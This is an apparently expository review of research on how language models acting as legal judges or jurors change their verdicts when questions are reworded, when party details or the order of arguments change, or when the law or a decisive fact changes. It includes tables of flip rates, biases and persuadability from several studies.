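| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 918 |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 1,045 |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 1,256 |

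The model gave both answers at least once in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations. The wording that changed its answers most asked whether it disagreed that the person was covered. With that wording, it gave the minority answer 61% of the time, compared with 9% for the plain question.

The total of 2,061 is so high partly because each model answered nine forms of each scenario, and a scenario counted if even one answer differed from the rest. If a model gave its less common answer to each form 10% of the time, independently of the other forms, both answers would appear in roughly 61% of scenarios. If it gave each answer 50% of the time, both would appear in 99.6%, the same as the observed share.

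The models weren't necessarily guessing. A model that replied "yes" to everything would also give both answers in every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in four of the forms and "not covered" in three. Some models do seem to favor "yes". When the researchers asked the instruction-trained Llama 70B whether it agreed that the person was not covered, it nearly always answered that he was not. When they asked whether it agreed that he was covered, the share of "covered" answers was 46 percentage points higher. Its interpretation of the insurance policy probably didn't change much between the two questions.

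The published counts imply that two forms of a question picked at random would produce different answers in about 47% of scenarios on average, and in 31% for GPT-4, the most consistent of the 15 models. Confusing questions explain only part of this inconsistency. Even without the four forms that most often produced minority answers, the models answered consistently in only 33% of cases.

People might also change their answers when a question is reworded. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to disagree with a negative statement, and in ordinary English "no" in reply to "Is he not covered?" can mean that he isn't. The people who judged these scenarios in an earlier survey saw only one form of the question, so the survey doesn't show how often rewording would have changed their answers.

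The models are also a poor guide to current chatbots. Fourteen were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, some without training to follow instructions, and the other was GPT-4. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities of the model's first word, so the models couldn't reason before answering. They chose such models to test the claim that learning from a huge amount of text is enough. They report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and two of the researchers found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, though its answers still differed from people's.

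A model may be consistent only because it gives the same answer whatever the facts of the case. With the plain question, three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios. A model that is sensitive to wording creates a different problem, because a party can try several wordings of a question and show the court only the answer that helps.

### Rewording the facts

In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama 3, responded to changes in the text of Chinese criminal cases. Each model read the facts and chose among four crimes, the correct one and three that lawyers easily confuse with it. Each change targeted one of three steps in a judge's reasoning: finding the law, matching the facts to it and reaching a conclusion. Legal experts helped design the changes so that the correct crime would stay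 the same.

The table gives the range across the five models on 3,323 cases. The falls are relative, so a fall from 80% to 72% accuracy counts as 10%.

| Change | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everyday synonym for a random word | −1.3% to 0.2% |
| Everyday synonym for a legally important word | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Legal synonym for a legally important word | 5.4% to 9.7% |
| Added remark that it was a fine day | −1.9% to 0.5% |
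| Added remark that the night was perfect for murder | 0.5% to 5.3% |
| Question that names a similar crime | 10.7% to 27.0% |
| Added text of the law on a similar crime | 2.9% to 30.6% |
| Added remark that a pupil suspects a similar crime | 8.5% to 37.7% |
| Added remark that a lawyer or judge suspects it | 19.3% to 44.2% |

Replacing words with everyday synonyms barely affected the models' accuracy, but using legal synonyms did affect it. Hu and colleagues infer that the models can't accurately tell legal concepts apart. The effect could also come from legal synonyms that weren't exact equivalents, since legal terms that look interchangeable often carry slightly different conditions. With everyday synonyms, some verdicts may still have changed, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in the accuracy figure.

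Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy much more than substituting synonyms did. Naming a wrong crime in the question lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 52%. Even a pupil's opinion, which has no legal weight, misled every model.

Some of the changes in the experiment may have been legally relevant. In one version, the researchers added typical elements of a similar crime to the end of the facts, and accuracy fell by 3% to 37%. Those elements can include the offender's state of mind or conduct, so switching to the similar crime may have been a reasonable response to the added text. In another version, they added that the offender had previously committed a similar crime. This is not evidence of which crime the offender committed this time, but it could properly affect the sentence.

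### Changing who the parties are

Researchers were testing legal prediction programs by swapping personal details before chatbots were used for law. In *LJPCHECK*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea from software testing and applied it to five programs trained to predict Chinese criminal judgments. Changing the name in a case should not affect the prediction, but the programs failed this test on 2% to 10% of the charges and 8% to 22% of the prison terms. When the gender was changed, they failed on 3% to 9% of the charges and 3% to 19% of the terms.

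The suite also checked whether prison terms moved in the right direction after legally relevant changes, such as the defendant's surrender to the police. The program NeurJudge did best on this check but worst at keeping prison terms steady when irrelevant details changed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such programs respond to every detail in the text instead of only those that matter in law.

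Dai and Lin (2025) ran a similar test on six small Chinese-language models in *JUDICIOUS*, a benchmark published by the Cognitive Science Society. The models had to name the charge in each case. Only 55 of the 550 original cases are real. Language models wrote the other 495 using the real ones as examples, though Dai and Lin describe their cases as authentic. Each case has 13 altered versions, which add a detail about the defendant's gender, sexual orientation, age, wealth or looks.

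For most of the six models, the share of correct charges changed by at most about three percentage points, and Dai and Lin conclude that most are robust. But that measure can be misleading. Llama2-Chinese's share rose by at most four points, yet the agreement between its answers to the original and altered cases was only about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its individual answers probably changed often, with gains and losses cancelling out.

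The most dramatic result is hard to interpret. When the case described the defendant as pretty, Lawyer-LLaMA's share of correct charges fell by 57 percentage points and its leniency score rose close to the maximum. But that score counts unusable answers as lenient, so the model may have just failed to name a charge. Predicting charges is also not a very sensitive test of prejudice, because a defendant's looks are unlikely to make a model call a theft something else. Sentencing leaves more room for bias, but the models predicted sentences too poorly for a useful test.

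#### JudiFair

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested whether changing details of a case changes the prison term a model gives. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered one attribute at a time, creating JudiFair, a data set of 177,100 case descriptions. Many of the 65 attributes describe the parties, such as a defendant's education. Others concern the judge, the lawyers or the procedure, such as whether the trial is broadcast online. The researchers removed cases where an attribute could matter legally, as a defendant's occupation does in a case about accepting bribes.

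They used three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the model's output changes when the attribute changes.
- Bias is a systematic difference in one direction, such as longer sentences for men than for women in otherwise identical cases.
- Uneven error means that the model's sentences are further from the court's for one group than for another.

A model can have one of the last two faults without the other. If the court gave a man and a woman 150 months each, and the model gives the man 100 and the woman 200, it is biased but equally wrong about both. If the court gave the man 150 months and the woman 120, and the model gives both 150, it treats them alike but is less accurate about the woman.

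The paper gives two figures, 15% and 18%, for the average inconsistency of 15 models at temperature 0. Some of this may arise because models can answer the same prompt differently each time, and even a change of one month counts as inconsistent. The bias measure is more informative because random changes tend to cancel out across many cases. Fourteen of the 15 models had more statistically significant biases than chance would explain, and 14 had significantly uneven errors.

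The biases were strongest for demographic attributes. Ten of 13 models gave significantly different sentences depending on the defendant's wealth, while only one did so for the victim's age. When gender had an effect, women generally got shorter sentences. Defendants registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. Earlier studies had found the same patterns in real courts. The level of the court also affected sentences even though the crime was the same, perhaps because higher courts usually hear more serious crimes.

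These results are stronger evidence that the biases exist than of how much they matter. With about a thousand cases per attribute, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The count also depends on the assumption that the tests of different attributes are independent, although they draw on the same pool of judgments.

More accurate models tended to be more biased. Hu and colleagues attribute this to learning from real judgments, which would include the courts' biases along with their sentencing habits. If so, a model that matches court outcomes more closely can also treat defendants less equally. But none of the models was accurate in absolute terms, as their sentences differed from the courts' by 65 months on average. Models with less consistent outputs had fewer statistically significant biases, but this doesn't show that they are fairer, because random variation makes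 a real bias harder to detect.

Newer and larger models were not less biased. Most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and don't reason before answering, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

#### A Czech divorce

Harašta and colleagues' study of the invented Czech divorce varied the parents' names as well as their failings. In its preliminary results, GPT-5 nano gave a father who had repeatedly harmed his wife an average of 2% of the children's time, while a mother who had harmed her husband got 22%.

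When the neutral labels "Parent1" and "Parent2" replaced the father and the mother respectively, the averages were 15% and 5%, which reversed the gap. The names seem to have mattered, but the answers varied widely, each average rests on at most 20 runs, and with nine failings some large gaps are likely by chance. The neutral labels may still have revealed gender, because Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, which a model could associate with mothers.

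### Checking that a paraphrase keeps its legal meaning

These tests work only if the altered case has the same correct verdict as the original. Suppose a researcher has a program reword 200 cases, and in 20 of them it accidentally changes the correct verdict, as "let the landlord know" does. A model that applied the law perfectly would change its verdict in those 20 cases, a flip rate of 10%, and would look less reliable than a model that ignored the difference and had a flip rate of 0%. In a test on human rights cases, paraphrases changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so an error of 10 percentage points would be serious.

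An automated similarity score may miss such mistakes, because "emailed" and "let know" are close in ordinary meaning. A better check is for a reviewer to confirm that each version keeps the facts the legal rule depends on. In the deposit dispute, these are when the tenant gave notice, when she left, how bad the flat was and whether she complained in writing. The reviewer should do this without seeing the model's answer, which could affect how they read the text.

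Zhang and colleagues had two lawyers independently check whether the program had made the intended change and whether the altered case supported the expected result. The lawyers approved 89.5% and 91.3% of the cases, so each rejected about one in ten, even though most of the changes were simple substitutions. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71, which works out to about 95% of cases, and a judge settled the rest. The rejection rates combine all the types of change they checked, so they can't simply be subtracted from the failure rates for names or gender.

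An edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged in most cases can change it in some. One test in *LJPCHECK* adds or removes the time of the crime, and a model passes if its judgment stays the same. Removing the dates from the deposit dispute would hide that the tenant gave only two days' notice.

Researchers can also limit the problem by changing less of the text. Purushothama and colleagues wrote their nine questions by hand and left the scenarios untouched. They contrast this with a study by Jonathan Choi, who had Claude 3.5 generate 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. Choi found that models were very sensitive to the paraphrases, some of which changed the wording more substantially. His design covers far more of the ways people might describe a dispute, but it makes it harder to be sure that the correct answer stayed the same.

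### What reduces the effect of wording?

*J&H* tested three remedies on four models to counter the added elements of a similar crime, and the results varied widely. When the elements came from the text of the law, adding the closest legal article cut Llama 3's loss of accuracy from 37% to 13% but barely helped Farui, a model specialised in law. Two worked examples cut Baichuan2's loss from 31% to 3% but raised Farui's from 12% to 27%. Telling the models to reason step by step changed the losses by only about three points in either direction. Adding the legal article does more than counter confusing wording, since the right article also points towards the right crime.

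*Which Changes Matter?* proposes a more elaborate system called LexGuard. GPT-5.2 acts as both prosecutor and defence, and in each role it extracts facts from the case and suggests which laws apply. Chen and colleagues have translated the conditions of each law into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the facts meet them. They report that this makes verdicts more consistent when the wording changes.

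The logic program will always reach the same result from the same facts and rules, but a language model still has to extract the facts. If the model interprets "let the landlord know" as a written complaint, the program will correctly apply the rule to an incorrect fact. However, a lawyer can look at the extracted facts and see where the mistake happened.

A simpler option is for a user to ask the question in several wordings and report any disagreement. The mix of wordings can bias the result. In the insurance test, "yes" means coverage in four of the seven yes-or-no questions and no coverage in the other three, so a model that always replied "yes" would favour coverage by four to three. With equal numbers of questions in each direction, its answers would tie, showing that it had no real verdict.

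The tenant in the deposit dispute could ask whether the landlord may keep the money and, in a separate conversation, whether he must return it. If the model answers "yes" to both, she should not rely on either answer. If both answers favour her, she has ruled out the wording of the question as a source of error, but both may still be wrong. In one insurance scenario, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered sudden leaks from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed.

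## Does the order or the quality of the arguments change the verdict?

In a lawsuit, one side speaks first, and one side often has the better lawyer. Speaking first should not help a side win. The effect of a better lawyer is harder to assess, because a good lawyer may point out something the judge missed or may only make a weak case sound strong. Researchers test models for both effects by changing the order of the material or the author of the arguments while keeping the facts and the law the same.

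### The order of facts and evidence

Liu and colleagues reordered the evidence in LFPBench, their benchmark of Chinese civil cases. For cases in which both sides had submitted evidence, they gave each model two versions of the evidence list, one with all the defendant's items first and one with them all last. The model predicted the facts from the evidence and then decided the claims. On average across six models, plaintiffs lost every claim in 6.0% of cases when the defendant's evidence came first and in 8.8% when it came last. In the real judgments, plaintiffs lost every claim in 17.2% of these cases.

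The researchers conclude that models favour the party whose evidence comes last. But nearly all of the increase comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, whose rate rose from 1.8% to 18.4%. The average for the other five models rose only from 6.8% to 6.9%, and GPT-4o's rate fell by about one point. However, GPT-4o gave plaintiffs complete wins less often when the defendant's evidence came last (12.3% against 16.3%), so it may have a weaker form of the same bias.

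Putting the defendant's evidence last also raised Claude's accuracy from 39.8% to 49.6%. In the other order, Claude almost never ruled against the plaintiff, so ruling for the defendant more often brought its verdicts closer to the courts'. Order bias can therefore improve a benchmark score, although it would be a fault in a judge.

The more items of evidence the plaintiff had compared with the defendant, the more the models tended to overestimate the plaintiff's chance of a complete win. The count alone is a poor reason to find for either side, because a long list of evidence can be weaker than a short one.

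Chen and colleagues changed the order of the evidence in their simulated Chinese civil trials and, in a separate test, strengthened one party's role. They rated how close the resulting judgments were to the real ones, so the ratings don't show whether either change affected who won.

Both studies changed how the parties' evidence was presented. No published study seems to have shuffled only the facts of a legal case, so the nearest evidence comes from other tasks. *Order Matters!* (2024), a study of finding faults in software, cites earlier work in which shuffling the premises of a logic problem lowered accuracy by more than 30%. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input almost always reduced accuracy, and that long inputs made models more vulnerable. Newer models still have this problem. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), models processed many items at once, and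 more than half of the models compared did worst when the items with the majority label were in the middle.

A legal version of this test would need some care, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on the one before it. "Two days later she left" shows how much notice the tenant gave only if it follows the sentence about her notice. If a researcher moves it to follow the email about the heating, the tenant appears to have left on 4 March, before she gave notice. A model that then changes its verdict may have interpreted the text correctly. The test would be fair if every fact were stated with its date.

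### Twenty judges and four advocates

The most detailed evidence on legal arguments comes from Suttle and Lillis. They wanted hard questions because a competent judge should get an easy one right whoever argues it. They therefore used 15 split decisions, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. The American cases came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data set, and OpenAI's o1 summarised the others in the same way.

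Suttle and Lillis picked GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as advocates to cover a range of skill. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. The advocates saw the facts and the central legal question for every argument, and for half of the arguments they also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

The judges were 20 set-ups of large and small models released in 2025, many of them the same model with more or less reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. It then had to reason step by step and name the party that should win. All 20 judges received the same randomly drawn combinations, so their results are directly comparable. Together they made about 24,000 decisions.

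### Swapping the two sides

To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials that had paired GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. These two advocates differed most in skill, so the effect of order had to outweigh a large difference in the quality of the arguments to change the verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro for this test, picked a different winner in 11% of the trials, compared with 58% for GPT-5 nano on its minimal reasoning setting.

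A changed winner can mean two things. The judge may have chosen whichever party came first both times, or whichever came second both times. In the remaining trials the same party won in both orders, once from the first position and once from the second. The share of all verdicts that go to the first party is therefore:

first-party wins = (1 − flip rate) / 2 + share of pairs in which the first party wins both times

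GPT-5 nano gave 51.3% of its verdicts to the first party and had a flip rate of 57.8%. The first term is 21.1%, so the first party won both times in 30.2% of the pairs and the second party in the other 27.6%. Mistral Small gave only 35.3% of its verdicts to the first party and had a flip rate of 35.4%. The first term is 32.3%, which leaves 3.0% for the first party and 32.4% for the second. The table applies the same calculation to other judges:

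| Judge | Winner changed | First party won both times | Second party won both times | Usual verdict without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 2.6% | 15.5% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23.3% | 2.6% | 20.7% | 90% |
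| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 19.0% | 5.2% | 88% |
| Mistral Small | 35.4% | 3.0% | 32.4% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 30.2% | 27.6% | 72% |

Position bias and flip rate are therefore different faults. GPT-5 nano has almost no position bias, yet swapping the parties changes more than half of its verdicts. Mistral Small flips less often, but nearly always towards the second party. If a court always presented the tenant's argument first, Mistral Small would repeatedly give landlords an advantage. GPT-5 nano would treat tenants and landlords about equally on average, but many of its individual verdicts would be close to random.

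Suttle and Lillis tested for position bias by checking whether the share of first-party wins differed significantly from 50%. It did for seven of the 20 judges, five of which favoured the second party. In their text, they also count Gemini as biased, but its share of 51.3% does not differ significantly from 50%.

This test can miss a bias because every pair with a consistent winner adds one win to each position, which moves the share towards 50%. A bias shows more clearly in the pairs where the winner changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget, the published rates are consistent with 116 pairs, 21 of which changed winner. In 18 of those 21, whichever party came second won both times. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time, although the original test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). So at least one of the leading models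 of 2025 probably had a position bias in these cases.

Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the second position also appears outside law. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. In the 908 pairs that the study classed as biased for Haiku, the model chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far less one-sided, choosing whichever came second in 68 pairs and whichever came first in 38. Haiku's bias therefore seems to come from the model rather than from the legal arguments.

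#### How much of the flipping is chance?

Some winners would have changed even without the swap. When the judges decided the same cases repeatedly without any arguments, they gave their usual verdict in 71% to 97% of calls. The researchers conclude that swapping the parties caused substantially more variation in almost all the judges than they showed without arguments.

Swapping the order of the arguments changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict in 18% of cases, clearly more than ordinary variation between calls would. It gives its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two identical calls would disagree in at most about 6% of cases. The effect of order is much less clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose verdict changed in 11% of cases. It gives its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two identical calls would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the variation is spread across the cases.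 Ordinary variation could therefore explain all of its changes.

The comparison is also indirect, because arguments can make a verdict more or less stable. Sending the same two arguments twice in the same order would have been a better control. Without that control, the direction of the flips is the more reliable evidence. Random flips should favour the first and second party about equally, so chance can't easily explain a result like 18 to 3.

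### Measuring persuadability

The second part of the study measures how far a verdict depends on who wrote the arguments. For a given pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability as:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and *n* is the number of trials between them. The score runs from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the win rate of the more successful advocate.

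Suppose that advocates A and B argue the deposit dispute 100 times, with A representing the tenant in 50 trials and the landlord in the other 50. A wins 45 trials when representing the tenant and 25 when representing the landlord. That gives A 70 wins and B 30, so persuadability is |70 − 30| / 200, or 0.2. The tenant evidently has the stronger case, but this doesn't affect the score, because each advocate represented the tenant equally often.

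Suttle and Lillis report that the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of trials on average, depending on the judge, though their highest published score works out at 70%. When they looked at each judge's most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the range was from 63% to over 90%. The table converts some of the scores into win rates, for arguments by advocates who had seen only the facts and the legal question:

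| Judge | Stronger advocate, all pairings | Most unequal pairing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger thinking budget | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 64% | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% |

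The averages slightly overstate the advantage of the stronger advocates. The formula counts only the size of the gap between two advocates, not which one is ahead, so chance differences always raise the score. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge who tossed a coin would get an average score of about 0.04 instead of 0, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%. That accounts for 4 of the 9 percentage points between 50% and 59%. All the results were still statistically significant, and chance cannot explain a win rate of 90%.

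A judge's persuadability score also depends on the advocates. Four equally skilled advocates would make every judge look hard to persuade. The scores can therefore be used to rank these 20 judges, but they don't measure how persuadable the judges would be in a courtroom with different lawyers.

### What a low score means

A model can get a low score either by assessing the case independently or by not assessing it at all. If it always finds for the tenant because it judges that the flat was unfit, each advocate wins when representing her and loses when representing the landlord, so the score is 0. A model that picks the winner at random also scores close to 0, as does one that always chooses the second party, provided the order of the parties is random.

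GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 judges, but its other results make independent judgment an unlikely explanation. It changed the winner in 58% of the swaps and was among the least stable judges without arguments. It had a statistically significant preference for one party in only eight of the 15 cases, or six when the advocates had seen the real lawyers' arguments, compared with 13 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget. In a separate test where judges heard only one side, GPT-5 nano was among the easiest to persuade.

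More reasoning made GPT-5 nano both steadier and more persuadable. At the medium setting, its flip rate fell from 58% to 31%, while its average persuadability rose from 0.09 to 0.14, or from 0.08 to 0.14 when the advocates had seen the real arguments. The second increase was the study's only significant effect of reasoning on average persuadability. The model had presumably become better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so a higher persuadability score can be an improvement for a model that judges this poorly.

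Among the large closed models, those using more reasoning were slightly less persuadable in five of six comparisons, and larger models were mostly harder to persuade than smaller ones from the same company. That fits the idea that stronger models rely more on their own analysis. But the differences were small, and the open models partly contradict the pattern, since Qwen3-8B was less persuadable than Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger.

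### How persuadable should a judge be?

A hearing is pointless if the judge can never change his or her mind. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, argues that the duty to hear both sides includes being open to persuasion by them. The reason is partly fairness to the parties and partly accuracy. For example, in the version of the deposit dispute in which the tenant only telephoned, a judge might sympathise with her and overlook the words "in writing". If the landlord's lawyer then points them out, the judge should change the verdict.

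A judge should not reach a different verdict just because one lawyer writes better. Suttle warns that a highly persuadable system would give a structural advantage to people who can afford the best advocates, human or artificial. If a landlord uses GPT-5.1 to argue their case and the tenant uses GPT-4o, DeepSeek 3.1 as judge would probably find for the landlord, even in a dispute that divides experts evenly.

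No one knows whether human judges would do better. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes the AI judges as potentially "very persuadable", but that description needs a point of comparison. Suttle acknowledges that comparing them with human judges would require experiments on judges. Human lawyers who argue well presumably win more often too, and the legal system accepts this to some degree. Suttle and Lillis therefore don't propose a correct score, but they say that small models that can't evaluate competing arguments are unsuitable as judges, and their evidence supports this.

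### Legal content or style?

A judge can score an argument highly for its substance or for its style. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two by giving advocates the points that real lawyers had made. This help should narrow the gap between weaker and stronger advocates if the weaker ones lose because they miss good legal points, but make little difference if they lose because they write less convincingly.

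The gap shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. The researchers then had two of the advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, argue against copies of themselves before four judges, with only one copy given the real lawyers' points. The copy with the extra points won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with a win rate of 56% to 68% for GPT-4o and 51% to 59% for GPT-5.1. Only one of the eight results was significant alone, but eight out of eight is unlikely to be chance. The larger benefit for GPT-4o suggests that it was missing some legal points, whereas GPT-5.1 had already found most of them.

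This is good evidence that legal content matters a little, but it doesn't show that style matters more. Legal content includes both knowing which points to make and explaining how each applies to the facts, and GPT-5.1 may have reasoned better from the same material.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis took this as a sign that content matters, assuming that models have more knowledge of American law and can better identify good arguments about it. But they also considered the opposite prediction, that less knowledge of a country's law would make a model easier to persuade. With only five cases from each country, the difference may have more to do with the cases than with the models' knowledge.

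#### The number and kind of arguments

Suttle and Lillis also looked for features that winning arguments had in common. Five judges, including all four versions of Qwen3, significantly favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, favoured the one who made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could exploit its preference, which is worrying because the number of points is a poor guide to their merit.

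Arguments based mainly on the law's wording did better than those based mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three. This doesn't prove that appeals to purpose are unconvincing, since lawyers often use them when the wording is against their client, as it is for the tenant who only telephoned.

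The labels behind these results are also rough. Two research assistants counted the points in 50 submissions and agreed on the number for only one submission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the full set, and its label for the main type of argument matched the final human label only half the time.

### Do people prefer the same arguments?

Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Like the model judges, both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, choosing them in 66% and 59% of the comparisons that included them.

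The model judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate did. One rated Gemini 3 Pro lowest, with 33%, and the other rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest, with 44%. GPT-4o got 44% and 49%. The researchers infer that the model judges respond to something in the arguments that the graduates didn't consider important.

This is possible, but the two graduates chose the same argument in only 100 of the 180 pairs, and they would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. With so little agreement, their choices can't establish what experts in general would prefer. The tasks also differed, since the graduates compared arguments for the same side, while the models had to decide a case between opposing sides. The result mainly shows how hard it is to say which of two legal arguments is better, so it is also hard to tell when a model has been persuaded for a good reason.

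### When the defendant speaks

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested how a defendant's statement to the jury affects the verdicts of models playing jurors. The benchmark, JuryBench, contains 500 invented American criminal cases with debatable outcomes. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the jurors' profiles and the defendants' statements, and a practising lawyer checked the cases and statements. Each of 20 models played 12 jurors, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and decided the cases with and without a statement of about 15 sentences.

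For most models, about 70% to 80% of the verdicts were equally severe with or without the statement. When the severity changed, the statement often made the verdict harsher. Wu rated each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crime, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. With Claude Opus 4.6, the statement led to a milder verdict in 7.9% of decisions and a harsher one in 13.7%. GPT-5.5 became milder and harsher about equally often, at 8.8% and 9.0%. Gemini 3 Flash was the clearest exception, with 15.0% milder and 5.3% harsher.

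The average changes were small, from 0.55 points milder to 0.59 points harsher on the 15-point scale. Wu doesn't subtract the changes that repeated identical calls would produce, so the statements probably changed fewer verdicts than the reported 20% to 30%. This objection applies less to the average shift towards harsher verdicts.

Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research in which most human jurors kept their first impression of a case. The similarity may be superficial, because a juror forms an opinion and then hears more, while the model judged the two versions separately and had no earlier opinion. Its verdict may have stayed the same because the statement added little to the evidence.

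The statements could also change a verdict for a good legal reason. In one case, a woman accused of concealing a murder weapon said she had been protecting her family from retaliation. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash found her guilty without the statement and acquitted her with it. Fear of retaliation can support a defence of duress, so the juror may have responded to relevant information rather than emotion. Expressions of remorse could make a guilty verdict more likely, because some simulated jurors treated an apology as an admission.

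Whether the defendant's background matched the juror's politics affected the response to a statement more consistently than how emotional or remorseful the statement was. Most models reduced the severity of the verdict more when the two matched. For example, a business owner's account of paying taxes and raising law-abiding children led a juror with opposing politics to choose a harsher verdict. Wu had instructed the models to play jurors with strong political views, so this shows how they imitate such people. A model asked to decide as a neutral judge might respond differently.

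## Does the verdict change when the law or a decisive fact changes?

A model that finds for the landlord in every deposit dispute has a flip rate of 0%. To tell this model from a careful one, researchers also have to change the law or a decisive fact and check whether the verdict changes.

In the deposit dispute, replacing the tenant's email with a telephone call is such a change, because the rule requires a written complaint. Rewording the email is not. If everyone agrees that the flat was unfit, four models might respond like this:

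| Model | Email about "heating" | Email about "radiators" | Telephone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule | Tenant | Tenant | Landlord |
| Always favours the landlord | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord |
| Always favours the tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | Tenant | Landlord | Landlord |

Researchers need both tests to identify the model that applies the rule. The first three models all look perfectly consistent if researchers only reword the email, and adding only the telephone call doesn't distinguish the model that applies the rule from the one that changes its verdict after any edit.

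### Two kinds of error

In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 matched pairs of Chinese criminal cases. In one version of each case, the facts establish the charge. In the other, one decisive condition is different, and the charge should fail because the conduct no longer fits the offence, the act was lawful, or the defendant was not culpable. A language model helped write the altered versions, and criminal-law annotators inspected a sample.

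The false-guilty rate is the share of altered cases in which a model still finds the charge established. The false-not-guilty rate is the share of original cases in which it wrongly rejects the charge. A model can lower the first rate by acquitting more readily, but this raises the second. Shifting all of GLM-4-9B's verdicts towards acquittal made 24.3% of its correct guilty verdicts wrong. The researchers' own method, which edits the model so that it responds to the decisive condition, corrected the same share of false-guilty verdicts as this shift but made only 7.1% of the correct guilty verdicts wrong.

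They also varied the evidence in 200 cases from another collection. Each case had four versions: the full facts, a shorter but sufficient account, an account without the decisive evidence, and a bare accusation. Before training on the task, Qwen3-8B found the charge established in 63% of the versions with insufficient evidence. After training on the matched pairs, it judged nearly all the pairs correctly but found the charge established in 96.5% of the versions with insufficient evidence. It had probably learned some feature of how the altered cases were written. A model can therefore pass a paired test for the wrong reason, so it is worth removing the basis for a verdict in more than one way. Both models are small, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the leading models of 2026.

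### Changing the article of law

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave each model the facts of 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. The Court had found a violation of Article 8 in half of them. They then asked about the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The models had to reason step by step, name the legal test or provision they relied on, and end with a verdict.

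The researchers made three further comparisons. They reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning. They replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing, which is the closest they came to removing the law. Finally, they drew a new sample in which the Court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, so that a correct model would change its verdict every time. The table shows how often five models did change their verdicts:

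| Model | Question reworded | Article 3 for Article 8 | Placeholder for Article 8 | Article 3 for Article 8, verdict should always change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 31.0% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 53.3% |
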